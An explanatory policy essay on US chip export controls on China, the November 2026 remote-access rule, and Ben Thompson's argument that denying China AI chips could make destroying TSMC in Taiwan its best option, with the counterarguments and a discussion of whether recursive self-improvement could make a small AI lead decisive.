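# Chip export controls on China and the danger of a one-sided lead in AI

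## AI chips, Taiwan and the American export controls

The United States limits the computing power for artificial intelligence (AI) that China can buy. Since October 2022, American companies and many foreign ones have needed a US government licence to sell China the most capable AI chips or the machines that make them, and for most of that time the government's policy was to refuse. In November 2026 the government extended the restrictions to Chinese companies that rent such chips abroad. Supporters of these export controls want to keep American developers ahead of Chinese ones. Critics, including the technology analyst Ben Thompson, ask what China would do if the policy succeeded. One company, TSMC, makes nearly all the advanced AI chips that American firms design, and most of its factories are on Taiwan, an island that Beijing claims and has never ruled out taking by force.

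### What an AI chip does

A large AI model is essentially a very long list of numbers, called parameters. To produce a word, the computer turns the text so far into numbers and multiplies them by a large share of the parameters. An ordinary computer's processor does a few of these multiplications at a time, while an AI chip, such as Nvidia's H200 or Huawei's Ascend, does many thousands at once but has few other uses. People in the field call a company's or country's total capacity for these calculations "compute".

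Training a model means finding good values for its parameters. The developer runs an enormous amount of text through the model in small pieces, called tokens, and after each batch adjusts the parameters slightly so that the model predicts the next token better. A common rule of thumb is that this takes six arithmetic operations per parameter per token. Meta reported that Llama 3.1, released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on roughly 15.6 trillion tokens, which works out to about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. Meta used Nvidia's H100 chip, which can do nearly 10¹⁵ operations a second in theory and perhaps 40 per cent of that in practice. At that rate, training would take a single H100 some 3,000 years, or around ten weeks with 16,000 of them, about the number Meta used. The chips must also exchange their results continually, so the speed of the links between them matters a good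 deal.

Running a finished model takes far less arithmetic per word than training it, but the whole model has to fit in fast memory. At two bytes per parameter, Llama 3.1 405B takes up 810 gigabytes. An H200 holds 141 gigabytes, so a single copy needs at least six chips, and a popular service runs many copies. AI agents that work on a task for hours add to the demand for chips. A developer short of chips therefore has to choose between training its next model and serving customers of its current one.

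### From design to data centre

Nvidia designs chips but owns no chip factories. It sends its designs to the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which prints them onto silicon wafers. TSMC prints the finest patterns with extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML builds. TSMC has opened a plant in Arizona, but most of its advanced production remains in Taiwan.

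With ordinary memory, the processor would spend much of its time waiting for data, so designers surround it with high-bandwidth memory, which is made of stacked memory chips. The suppliers are SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. Joining the processor and memory on one base is a separate step called packaging, and TSMC also does much of this in Taiwan. Other firms then build the packaged chips into servers, and a data centre operator installs them by the thousand with power, cooling and a fast network.

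China has its own supply chain for AI chips, in which Huawei designs the Ascend and SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, manufactures it. SMIC cannot buy extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines because the Dutch government has not allowed ASML to sell them to China. It makes fine patterns with older machines by exposing the same layer several times, which is slower and ruins more chips. High-bandwidth memory is another weak point.

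The foreign direct product rule can extend American export law to chips made abroad, including in Taiwan, if American software or equipment was used to make them. Practically every advanced chip factory depends on some, so Washington can forbid TSMC to make certain chips for Huawei.

### Chips, machines and rented time

The controls can apply to finished chips, to chipmaking equipment, or to remote access, which means renting chips in data centres outside China. A finished chip adds to China's compute once switched on, and it stays in China even if Washington later changes its policy. A lithography machine adds no compute at first, but it can be used to make chips for years. Rented chips stay abroad, and their owner can cut the customer off. These differences matter because some critics of the present policy would lift the restrictions on selling finished chips and tighten the ban on chipmaking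 machines. They want Chinese developers to keep buying from Nvidia and Chinese chipmakers to find it hard to replace Nvidia.

Until late 2026 the export controls did not cover remote access to chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that writes the controls, had advised that a company renting out computing capacity ships nothing to its customer and so needs no licence, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Chinese companies therefore turned to renting chips abroad. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became top ten importers of AI chips, out of proportion to the size of their economies. The historian Chris Miller, in *Jensen Huang or no Jensen Huang, China has an AI problem*, mentions a reported $1.2 billion contract between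 Tencent and a data centre in Japan, and ByteDance's rentals in Malaysia. He cites estimates that rented chips supply a fifth of the AI computing power of Chinese technology companies, a share that could have reached a third in 2027. He also notes that some analysts argued at the time for leaving remote access unrestricted, because China's dependence on rented American chips would give Washington leverage.

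Chips can also reach China through smuggling. According to The Straits Times' *Five ways the US and China clash over AI* (2026), the Justice Department charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro Computer with helping to send servers with restricted Nvidia chips to China; he has pleaded not guilty. A White House official has also accused the Chinese developer Moonshot AI of obtaining Nvidia chips illegally and using others remotely through Thailand. Beijing disputes the accusation.

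### The rules from 2022 to mid-2026

The Bureau issued the first rules on October 7, 2022. They restricted a chip only if it was fast both at computing and at exchanging data with other chips. In response, Nvidia made the A800 and the H800, which computed at full speed but exchanged data more slowly, and sold them lawfully in China. In October 2023 the Bureau replaced the communication test with a limit on performance density, a chip's computing power relative to its area, as Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* explains. The same revision extended licensing requirements to 43 countries, to stop resale through third parties, and covered more chip-making equipment, apparently to match Japanese and Dutch restrictions.

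The Biden administration tightened the controls further in its last weeks. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) added controls on chip-making equipment and, according to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs in *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*, on high-bandwidth memory. Late in 2024, analysts who took apart a Huawei Ascend found a TSMC-made chip inside. The bureau's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), issued in January, introduced new procedures for chip factories and packaging firms to check whom they are working for.

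That month the Bureau also published the AI Diffusion Rule, the most ambitious of the series. It would have required a licence to export advanced chips anywhere in the world, with exceptions for close allies and a cap per country for many others, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025). The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, but the older controls on China stayed in place. That same week, the Bureau warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere in the world risked breaking American law, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025).

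In December 2025 the administration changed direction and agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, a chip one generation behind its best. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into law on January 15, 2026, replacing a presumption of denial with case-by-case review of applications. Under the text in the Federal Register, shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the seller ships to customers in the United States, production for China may not take factory capacity away from American customers, and the buyer must screen out unauthorised remote users.

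Under the new policy, the Commerce Department approved shipments of nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese companies from December 2025 to May 2026, according to a House Foreign Affairs Committee disclosure reported in The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback* (2026). Some of the approved buyers, including Alibaba and Tencent, are on the Pentagon's list of companies with alleged links to the Chinese military. Deliveries were probably far smaller than the approvals, because the companies did not have to buy the chips and Beijing has been trying to do without American chips for the sake of self-reliance, as the consultancy Rhodium Group describes in *Recursive Self-Denial*. If The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO After Board Vote* (2026) is right about Nvidia's November 17 earnings call, the company had stopped shipping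 licensed H200s to China by then.

### November 2026

Megaspeed International, a company in Singapore, bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips and rented out computing power from data centres in South-East Asia to customers that included Chinese companies. American authorities have been investigating it since 2024 on suspicion of passing some of the chips to China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

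In the autumn of 2026 the New York Times reported that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's co-founder and chief executive, had an affair with Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive (no relation), and that American intelligence agencies suspected her of spying for China. Beijing denies that she spied for China. The Tribune's *What we know after Jensen Huang resigns as Nvidia CEO* reports that he apologised to employees for having been unfaithful to his wife, and that Nvidia said it had no reason to believe that its secrets or national security had been harmed. He resigned on November 12, after reports of a second affair, with an Nvidia executive. The board unanimously reinstated him eleven days later, a day after President Trump publicly asked for his return. According to The Straits Times' *Nvidia reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO*, the board had heard from senior officials and saw no risk to national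 security, but its own investigation continues. Orton (2026), in *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote*, reports that Trump said the attorney general had confirmed the government had no evidence of unlawful conduct.

The more important event for the export controls came on November 15, between the resignation and the return, when the Commerce Department announced an interim final rule to close the remote-access gap. Such a rule takes effect before the public has commented on it. The announcement, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), uses "super intelligence" as the administration's new name for AI. The rule concerns ordinary AI chips and servers and has no special connection with superintelligence in the older sense of AI that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly every field.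 The announcement also contains the unusual admission that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule. WilmerHale takes that as a sign that the government disagreed internally over whether to issue the rule at all. Rush Doshi, a China adviser in the Biden White House, attributed the rule to the Huang scandal, according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*.

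According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world if it knows that the centre will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies that are based, or have a parent company, in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second times the length in bits of the numbers it works on. VOA puts this at about 330 advanced Nvidia chips, and The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts it at about 750. The figures differ because VOA's fits the B200, which rates about 36,000 units, while The Vanguard USA's fits the older H100 and H200, which rate about 15,800.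 The limit is low, since Meta used more than twenty times 750 H100s for Llama 3.1.

Systems that recommend products or videos to consumers are exempt. The rule also requires a licence for chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil unless the recipient is an American company, and it requires data centres abroad to identify their end users if they serve Chinese companies, as Tang (2026) reported in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*. It makes it harder for chip factories to accept work from designers whom the Bureau has not approved, and it formally abolishes the AI Diffusion Rule.

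The legal basis for the ban on renting advanced chips to Chinese companies is open to dispute. The Bureau maintains that such rentals have been illegal since October 2023, when it barred exports to third countries "for an entity" with headquarters in China. Lawyers writing in the National Law Review find this hard to take seriously, given what the Bureau told companies in the meantime. Before acting under its existing powers, the Bureau had also urged Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it believed it needed new powers to ban these rentals.

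On November 23, hours after Huang's reinstatement, the department added Megaspeed and six other firms in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to the Entity List. Nobody may send listed firms goods covered by American export law without a licence, which officials will usually refuse. The department cited a "significant risk" that the firms are or may become involved in diverting chips, which is less than a finding that they did so, according to The Straits Times' *Three Malaysia-based entities among seven in S-E Asia on US trade blacklist*. Yeni Şafak's *US adds 7 firms, including Alibaba-owned company, to export blacklist* reports that Alibaba owns one of the seven, Apex Enterprise Solutions, and calls its inclusion "erroneous". Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, doubts that the listing covers foreign-made chips, because it lacks the footnote that normally extends a ban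 to them. The Bureau rejects his reading, according to Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban*.

The remote-access rule took effect when it was published on November 19, 2026, and was still in force in early December. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), of December 1, and Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026), of December 3, both treat it as in force in their advice to clients. Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the limit have until mid-February 2027 to obtain a licence, and the public may comment until January 19. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026, and members of both parties hope to attach several export-control bills to the year-end defence legislation. Nobody can say yet how strictly the administration will enforce these measures. Rhodium Group expect muddled enforcement,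 but they estimate that strict enforcement, with an end to H200 licences, would increase the American lead in compute in 2027 from sixfold to twelvefold.

### The stated purpose

The American government has justified the controls mainly in military terms. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) says the aim is to deny China critical technologies that it could use "to modernize its military capabilities" and so endanger the security of America and its allies. The remote-access rule, as quoted by Holland & Knight, similarly aims to "prevent certain foreign actors from leveraging advanced computing power based on U.S. technology" against American security and foreign policy.

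American officials have had a larger ambition from the start. By Miller's account, they had already concluded in 2022 that American power would grow, especially in relation to China, if the leading AI companies and the largest data centres were in the United States. In September 2026 Trump said more bluntly that "whoever wins AI, wins." One can imagine China living with the limited aim of keeping particular chips out of its weapons laboratories, but winning is a different aim. In these statements officials explain what they want China to go without, but not how far behind they want it to stay, for how long, or what they expect its government to do once it concludes that it cannot catch up.

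## The argument that a successful chip ban invites an attack

Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, asked in March 2026 on TBPN, a daily talk show about technology, "What happens if we get super powerful AI and China doesn't?" He answered that bombing TSMC out of existence would become China's best option, even with all the consequences. Thompson lived in Taiwan for nearly two decades and says this biases him. He presents the argument as a prediction about how governments with missiles would act, and he takes no pleasure in it.

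### How Thompson came to it

Thompson started from the silicon shield, an older idea that Taiwan is safer because other countries, including China, need its chips. When the United States acted against the Chinese telecoms company ZTE in 2018, he predicted that China would invest more heavily in its own chips. Two years later, the first Trump administration barred Huawei from manufacturing at TSMC. Thompson then wrote that a war would almost certainly wreck some of Taiwan's factories, that China and the United States both needed them, and that cutting China off from TSMC weakened one of the reasons for peace. He made this argument more than two years before ChatGPT was released, and it did not involve AI.

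Thompson brought AI into the argument in February 2025, in Stratechery's *AI Promise and Chip Precariousness*. By then the American AI industry relied completely on TSMC, while Chinese developers were learning to manage with Huawei's Ascend chips, SMIC's factories and DeepSeek's unusually efficient models. In his view, the United States had reduced China's dependence on Taiwan while increasing its own.

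In the same article, Thompson argues that China has held off from attacking Taiwan partly because each year of waiting has left it stronger. Its forces have overtaken Taiwan's, it makes far more of the world's goods than America does, and since the invasion of Ukraine it can get more of its oil and food overland from Russia. If the United States were about to acquire AI that mattered in war and China could not, waiting would instead leave China weaker, and it would be prudent to attack sooner.

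In January 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, said that selling advanced chips to China was a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Thompson took up the comparison in Stratechery's *TSMC Risk*. For a few years after 1945 only the United States had nuclear weapons, and the Soviet Union could not easily destroy the plants that made them because they were deep inside America. Advanced AI depends on factories that China could hit with missiles without landing troops. Thompson concluded that if only the United States had AI that gave it an unassailable military advantage, China's best strategy would be to put TSMC out of operation.

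Thompson put the argument most sharply two months later in Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment*. Most of the article is about Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over the company's refusal to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Thompson argued that no government would tolerate a private company that held something as powerful as nuclear weapons and set its own terms for its use. He expects Beijing to reason about Washington in much the same way. If China cannot have AI, he wrote, it can fairly easily make sure that nobody does, and at that point destroying TSMC becomes "game theory optimal". Amodei has acknowledged that an attack on Taiwan would slow the spread of AI, but Thompson told TBPN that Amodei had not thought nearly enough about the possibility.

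### The argument in five steps

Thompson has never set the argument out formally. Put together from these texts, it runs as follows:

1. AI may become as decisive as nuclear weapons.
2. Export controls could leave the United States as the only country with such AI.
3. That AI depends on factories within reach of Chinese missiles.
4. China, cut off from those factories, would lose little by destroying them.
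5. Destroying them would therefore become China's best move.

Thompson himself believes the claims about the factories, but he takes the claims about AI from the people he is arguing with. In March 2026 he called it obvious that current models did not yet rival the American military, and a year earlier he had taken DeepSeek's success as a reason to doubt that Washington could cut China off from AI at all. He doesn't need to believe either of the first two premises, since his argument is aimed at people who support the controls because they believe both.

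Each step of this argument is open to doubt, including the comparison with nuclear weapons. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for DeepSeek, China, OpenAI, NVIDIA, xAI, TSMC, Stargate, and AI Megaclusters*, the chip analyst Dylan Patel expects that when very capable AI arrives, there will be too few chips and too little electricity to use it everywhere at once. A nuclear bomb alters the balance of power almost as soon as it exists, but AI may spread through armies and industries so gradually that one country never gets the chance to dictate to another.

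The record so far counts against the idea of an American monopoly. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick (2025), in *Taiwan’s Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target*, put the leading Chinese models only a few months behind the American ones, so China has hardly been left without the technology.

Thompson is right that TSMC's Arizona plant does not yet end American dependence on Taiwan, because in January 2026 its chips still had to go back there for packaging and testing. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick did not expect the United States to gain any meaningful independence from Taiwan before 2030. But even if TSMC were completely destroyed, American developers would lose only the supply of new chips and would keep all the chips they had already installed.

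Chips might be a small part of what China stands to lose in a war, which would also put at risk its export trade and, as Patel says, the raw materials it ships through the Strait of Malacca.

An attack is China's best option only if it would serve China better than theft, sabotage, bargaining and further investment in Chinese chips, but Thompson compares it with little except waiting.

### Lower costs and larger gains

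Thompson joins two effects of the controls that are worth keeping apart. The controls make an attack cheaper for China because they end its dependence on Taiwan's factories. They also make an attack more rewarding, because they enlarge the American lead that it would bring down. Thompson uses no formula, but a rough one helps. Suppose that:

- W is what a war would cost China, leaving chips aside;
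- D is the value to China of the chips it would no longer get from Taiwan;
- L is what China would gain by halting an American lead in AI;
- P is what it would gain politically, above all by taking control of the island.

An attack is then worthwhile for China if P + L is greater than W + D. Export controls reduce D and increase L. Both changes make an attack somewhat more attractive, though together they may not be enough if W is very large. Limiting the attack to missile strikes on a few factories would reduce W, but much of it would remain, and P would be about zero because the strikes would bring China no closer to governing Taiwan.

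China's dependence on Taiwan's chip factories can fall without the United States gaining a lead in AI. Thompson was thinking only of this dependence when he gave his warning in 2020. If Huawei and SMIC caught up with Nvidia and TSMC, China would have as much AI as the United States and so no American lead to bring down, but it would have one less reason to leave Taiwan's factories standing.

A lead can also become dangerous while China still depends on Taiwan. If Chinese companies kept buying their phone processors from TSMC while American companies pulled far ahead in AI, China would have a good deal to lose from an attack, but its leaders might still decide that the lead was worse. This could happen without export controls if American companies spent more on data centres. The lead and the loss of dependence on Taiwan both add most to the risk of an attack when China can neither buy AI chips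 nor make enough of its own, which is roughly what supporters of the controls would call success.

*US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors*, a 2025 brief from the International Center for Law & Economics, describes two ways the controls reduce China's dependence on TSMC. As long as Chinese companies cannot buy from TSMC, they would lose nothing if a war destroyed it. The controls also encourage China to build advanced factories of its own. Washington could reverse the first effect by changing the rules, but it may be unable to restore the dependence once those factories are good enough. If Thompson is right, his remedy works less well the longer the United States waits.

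By August 2025, the controls appeared to have removed only a small part of D. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY POD* that month, Lennart Heim of the research organisation RAND said that almost every Chinese company could still manufacture at TSMC as long as the product was not an AI chip. Chris Miller added that phone and PC processors made up most of the advanced chips that Taiwan sold to China. Heim also expects Chinese chipmaking to improve whatever Washington does about AI, because phone makers, including Huawei, always want more advanced chips and Beijing regards the industry as an existential priority. China's need for Taiwan would therefore probably have shrunk without the controls, though more slowly.

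Thompson would presumably reply that American dependence matters too. TSMC also makes vast numbers of older, simpler chips for cars, stereos and refrigerators. China is building many factories to make them, but American companies see no reason to, because TSMC's old plants have already paid for themselves and can undercut any new one. Destroying TSMC would therefore deprive American industry of basic parts as well as AI chips, which gives China a reason to attack even if AI doesn't become decisive.

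Jordan Schneider, who hosts ChinaTalk, doubts that a larger American lead makes war more likely. He suggests that if American and Taiwanese forces had much better AI than China's, a leader in Beijing might see no chance of winning and not attack. In the terms used above, the lead raises W as well as L. Which rises faster may depend on timing, because AI that American and Taiwanese forces already have makes attacking them riskier, while AI that is still a year or two away gives China a reason to attack before it arrives.

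### Others who reached the same conclusion

Three weeks before Thompson's February 2025 article, Lex Fridman asked Patel on his podcast whether the controls might push China towards military action. Patel, who said he was no expert in geopolitics, called this "the big risk". The further Washington pushes China away from the best technology, he said, the more likely China is to decide that nobody should have it. He thought that China might blockade Taiwan or subvert its politics instead of invading, and that the rest of the world would suffer more than China.

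Powers-Riggs and Bresnick, who work at two research centres in Washington, make the case without citing Thompson. In their version China seizes Taiwan, so it achieves unification and levels the field in AI at the same time. They also add a deadline. TSMC has promised to spend more than $100 billion on factories, packaging and research in the United States. Once those plants can work without Taiwan, an attack on the island will do much less damage to American AI, so China has an incentive to act before then. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick are careful about how much weight this can bear. They think that politics will decide what China does about Taiwan, that a weak economy and an untested army give Xi Jinping good reasons to wait, and that Beijing may regard talk of artificial general intelligence, or AGI, as hype. (AGI usually means AI that can match or exceed people at most kinds of work.)

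*A Costly Illusion of Control*, a 2025 essay in The Cairo Review, warns that Chinese leaders might take action against Taiwan that they would otherwise never have considered if they believed American companies were close to AGI and were getting there with chips made on the island. That belief could lead them to act even if it were wrong. The essay describes a similar danger for data centres, which either country might attack if it thought the other was about to win.

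Schneider gave the most direct reply to Thompson, whose argument he said had by then spread to the administration and Congress. He thinks chips would rank about twelfth among the concerns of a Chinese leader deciding on war, behind politics in Beijing and Taipei, whether corruption had ruined the army, and whether America would fight and Japan would let it use its bases. Thompson had complained that his opponents treat China as a prop in an American story, but Schneider thinks Thompson does the same by treating invasion as China's only possible response. DeepSeek's engineers, he argues, have shown that Chinese companies respond to restrictions by finding ways to compete. Heim was milder and accepted Thompson's argument "on the margin".

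Schneider's list is persuasive if AI is one important industry among several, and he describes it as something that might shake the world over fifty years. The list does not really answer the argument on its own terms, because AI would rank much higher than twelfth if it were about to settle which country was stronger. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how important AI will be, and only partly about China. Miller looked for signs of what Beijing believed and noticed that SMIC was still using its best production lines for phone chips, which would be an odd choice for a country that thought it was in a race for AGI. In August 2025, at least, China's leaders did not seem to see the danger that would make them attack.

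### A dilemma for supporters of the controls

The argument leaves supporters of the controls with an awkward choice between saying that AI is an ordinary technology, useful like cars and phones, and saying that it will be decisive.

Strict controls achieve little if economic change continues as it has for the past twenty years. In that case, Patel said, they guarantee that China will win in the long run. China has plenty of engineers and can build power stations and data centres faster than America can. The controls also give it a reason to build a chip industry, and they take customers away from Nvidia and TSMC. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who appeared on the same podcast, added that China might eventually make more chips than the rest of the world and sell them to everybody.

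If AI is decisive, however, the controls may be very valuable, and for the same reason China could not tolerate their success. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* describes the strategy as pushing China back as far as possible while the United States races towards AGI, in the belief that the first country to get there will dominate for a hundred years. If Beijing comes to share that belief, it is unlikely to accept the controls calmly. Patel thinks the controls can work only if AI changes society enormously within a few years. He expects that to happen, but he also sees an attack on Taiwan as the great risk of the controls.

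In an intermediate case, AI might matter a lot without being decisive, and the controls might leave China with less of it but still some. Lambert expects something close to this. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on about 2,000 chips, and export controls are unlikely to keep so few out of a country of China's size. Running AI for hundreds of millions of people takes far more. Patel noted that training Llama 3 occupied only about 4 per cent of Meta's chips. On this view, Chinese developers will keep producing good models, but Chinese companies and ministries will get less use out of AI than American ones do.

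A lead of that kind could fall outside Thompson's dilemma. Schneider put Chinese demand for the H20, one of Nvidia's weaker chips, at $10 billion to $15 billion in 2025, which is a rough measure of the sales lost to the controls. A war over Taiwan would cost China far more. An American lead could therefore be worth much more than the lost sales and still not be worth a war to China.

But the lead would have to stay that size. If AI begins to speed up its own development, a moderate lead could grow into a large one, and China would have to guess early whether this would happen. Trump's talk of winning would do little to reassure China. Supporters who compare chips with nuclear weapons cannot use the middle case. It is open only to those who want a limited lead and can say where it should stop, and even they would need to convince Beijing that they meant it.

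### What Thompson would do instead

Thompson ultimately wants the American AI industry to run on chips made in the United States, beyond the reach of Chinese missiles. That will take years, so in the meantime he wants China to need Taiwan roughly as much as the United States does. He told TBPN that this would be a "safer equilibrium" than the present one.

His programme of February 2025 therefore begins with ending the ban on chip sales, ideally as part of a broader agreement with Beijing. Chinese companies could buy Nvidia's chips, and Huawei could have its own made at TSMC. Huawei's founder is said to have told Xi that the company can do without foreign chipmakers, but Thompson expects Huawei would choose TSMC if it could, since SMIC's chips are worse and falling further behind. SMIC would then get fewer orders, and Huawei would be in less of a hurry to replace TSMC. Selling Nvidia's chips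 to companies such as ByteDance and Alibaba would also keep their programmers on CUDA, Nvidia's software for its chips, instead of a Chinese rival.

Thompson wants the opposite for chipmaking machines. Existing restrictions have large loopholes because China is such a good customer of American equipment makers, and he would close them. SMIC depends almost entirely on Western machines for its best production line. If it cannot buy more, Chinese companies will have to keep using TSMC. The policy needs both parts, because if Washington banned the machines and kept the ban on chips, China would fall further behind without becoming any more dependent on Taiwan, which by Thompson's reasoning is the most dangerous combination.

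The rest of the programme is about factories in America. Thompson would subsidise plants for older kinds of chip, which no company would build for profit while TSMC exists. For the most advanced chips he turns to Intel, the only American company near TSMC's level. The government would arrange for Broadcom or Qualcomm to take over Intel's processor business very cheaply, in return for guaranteed orders to Intel's factories. It would also pay part of the cost of Nvidia chips made in those factories. If Nvidia refused, the government would place a huge order for Intel's own AI chips and let companies use them free if they published the results. He also proposes subsidies for new chip designers that manufacture at Intel, and protection from copyright claims for AI models made on American chips if the developers release their training data.

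By January 2026 Thompson had come to think that ordinary commercial pressure was more likely to reduce the industry's dependence on Taiwan. Companies seldom pay to insure themselves against a war that may never come, but they do notice lost sales, and by then the large American technology companies were saying they could not get enough chips. TSMC planned to invest $52 billion to $56 billion in 2026, up from $41 billion the year before, but a factory takes two or three years to build, and TSMC's chief executive did not expect much new capacity before 2028. Thompson hopes the shortage will drive TSMC's customers to Intel and Samsung, which would make the industry less dependent on Taiwan as a side effect.

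He wrote in 2025 that some of his proposals go against his principles or are even "downright dangerous". Selling chips would, in his words, "unleash China in terms of AI", and he conceded in 2026 that it would probably give China autonomous weapons much sooner. Banning the sale of chipmaking machines to China might push it into making its own, and would leave Western equipment makers with less money for research. He told TBPN that he understood the case against selling chips and could make it himself if he had to. He thinks every available policy is bad, but that a war that destroyed TSMC would be worse than China having better AI.

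American policy has followed only some of his advice. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimated that the rule of January 2026 could allow exports of up to a million chips. But Washington has not let Huawei return to TSMC, and the remote-access rule of November 2026 goes against his advice. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* also points out that a plan to keep China dependent on American technology does not fit Beijing's drive for self-reliance.

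Thompson's advice on chips has become more cautious. In February 2025 he wanted China to have "top-of-the-line" Nvidia chips. When Trump approved the H200 that December, Thompson agreed with the decision in Stratechery and called it a return to longstanding American policy. In March 2026 he told TBPN that China should get chips "a generation or two behind", which he described as the usual American practice. He gave no reason for the change, but it weakens his case. Older chips might restore some of China's dependence, but they would also preserve an American lead, which he says would make an attack worthwhile. He still wants Huawei to manufacture at TSMC, and in the interview he put no limit on how advanced Huawei's chips could be. If Huawei could use TSMC's best production lines, it might soon have little need for Nvidia's older chips, and much of the lead that the restriction preserves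 would disappear.

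## Whether chip controls could give one side a decisive lead

Thompson's warning applies only if export controls can leave the United States with AI powerful enough to be decisive and China without it. He adopted this premise from supporters of the controls. By late 2026, American companies had many times more compute than Chinese ones, yet the best Chinese models were only months behind. In *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) judged that the United States and its allies were dominant in chips and cloud computing, but that China was level with them in AI models.

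### What would make a lead decisive

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, used "decisive strategic advantage" to mean technological and other advantages great enough for "complete world domination". A commercial lead falls far short of that. If American companies had the best models and earned most of the money, China would be poorer and perhaps weaker, but it would still have its army, its nuclear weapons and the freedom to refuse American demands.

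Even a large military lead may not be decisive if it is temporary. The American nuclear monopoly that Thompson cites lasted from 1945 to 1949, and it did not let the United States dictate terms to the Soviet Union, which blockaded West Berlin in 1948. The Americans had few bombs in the first years, the Soviet army could have overrun much of western Europe, and Soviet spies had obtained enough of the American design to speed up work on a Soviet bomb.

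The United States has roughly a six-month lead in AI, a technology that China can copy. At the present pace, that lead probably isn't decisive, because armed forces usually need more than six months to buy a new system, test it and train people to use it, and by then the rival has something similar. The lead could be decisive if the AI could quickly do something irreversible, such as disabling China's nuclear forces, if the United States could stop the copying, or if American AI improved enormously within those six months.

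### Whether a small lead could run away

That last possibility depends on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI. Rhodium Group describe it as a spectrum. AI developers have for years used AI to write code and make their chips run more efficiently. At the far end, which Rhodium call full recursive self-improvement, models build their successors without human help.

Suppose that two countries make progress at the same steady speed, with one six months ahead, and that research goes ten times faster once a country's models reach a threshold of this kind. The leader reaches it first, and over the next six months makes as much progress as it used to make in five years. Then the follower reaches the threshold and speeds up by the same factor. It is still six months behind, but those six months now contain five years of progress at the old speed.

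In this example the lead becomes very large but not permanent. To make it permanent, the leader would have to use its six months to hold the follower back, or the follower would have to speed up less than the leader. Export controls could cause the second, because automated researchers and their experiments both run on chips. A country with a twelfth of its rival's compute might speed up its research only threefold or fourfold, and it would then fall further behind every month.

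Bostrom made a similar argument about the time AI would take to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If this took hours or days, the first project would probably finish before any other had started. If it took decades, several projects would advance together. He thought either outcome was possible if it took months or years, and most of the present argument is about transitions of that length.

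In Rhodium's account, Anthropic and many advocates of strict controls believe that full recursive self-improvement may be only months away and that the United States has little time to use its advantage in chips. Nvidia's Jensen Huang and others see self-improvement as one more step in the normal development of AI. Both views suit the companies' business interests, since Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and Nvidia wants to sell them chips.

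The evidence of 2026 supports neither side fully. Epoch AI is a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. Its April paper, *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), called the gains from using AI in AI research "maybe noticeable but not game-changing", though its author expected this to change within a few years. In December Rhodium judged that full recursive self-improvement was not yet possible but might be near. These are judgements, and settling the dispute would require measuring how much faster research goes when AI does most of it. Even then, chip supply could limit progress. Epoch found that AI companies already use most of their compute for experiments, so a company with a million automated researchers might have most of them waiting for chips.

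Early in 2026, some analysts doubted that AI was approaching any threshold. Brookings' February commentary *If superintelligence isn’t imminent* argued that making models larger had stopped producing dramatic gains and that future progress would come from useful applications. It concluded that Trump was probably right to loosen the controls, because strict ones would shut American companies out of the most valuable part of the world's largest chip market and increasingly capable Chinese chips would replace theirs.

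Later results have made the claim of a plateau out of date. On Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests, GPT-4 scored about 126 in March 2023 and GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, a rise of about ten points a year. Judging by a comparison that Epoch AI published, GPT-5.5, which OpenAI had released by June 2026, was about eight points better than GPT-5, so the pace had hardly changed. In 2026 Anthropic built Claude Mythos, which 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* describes as the first AI model to raise serious national security concerns.

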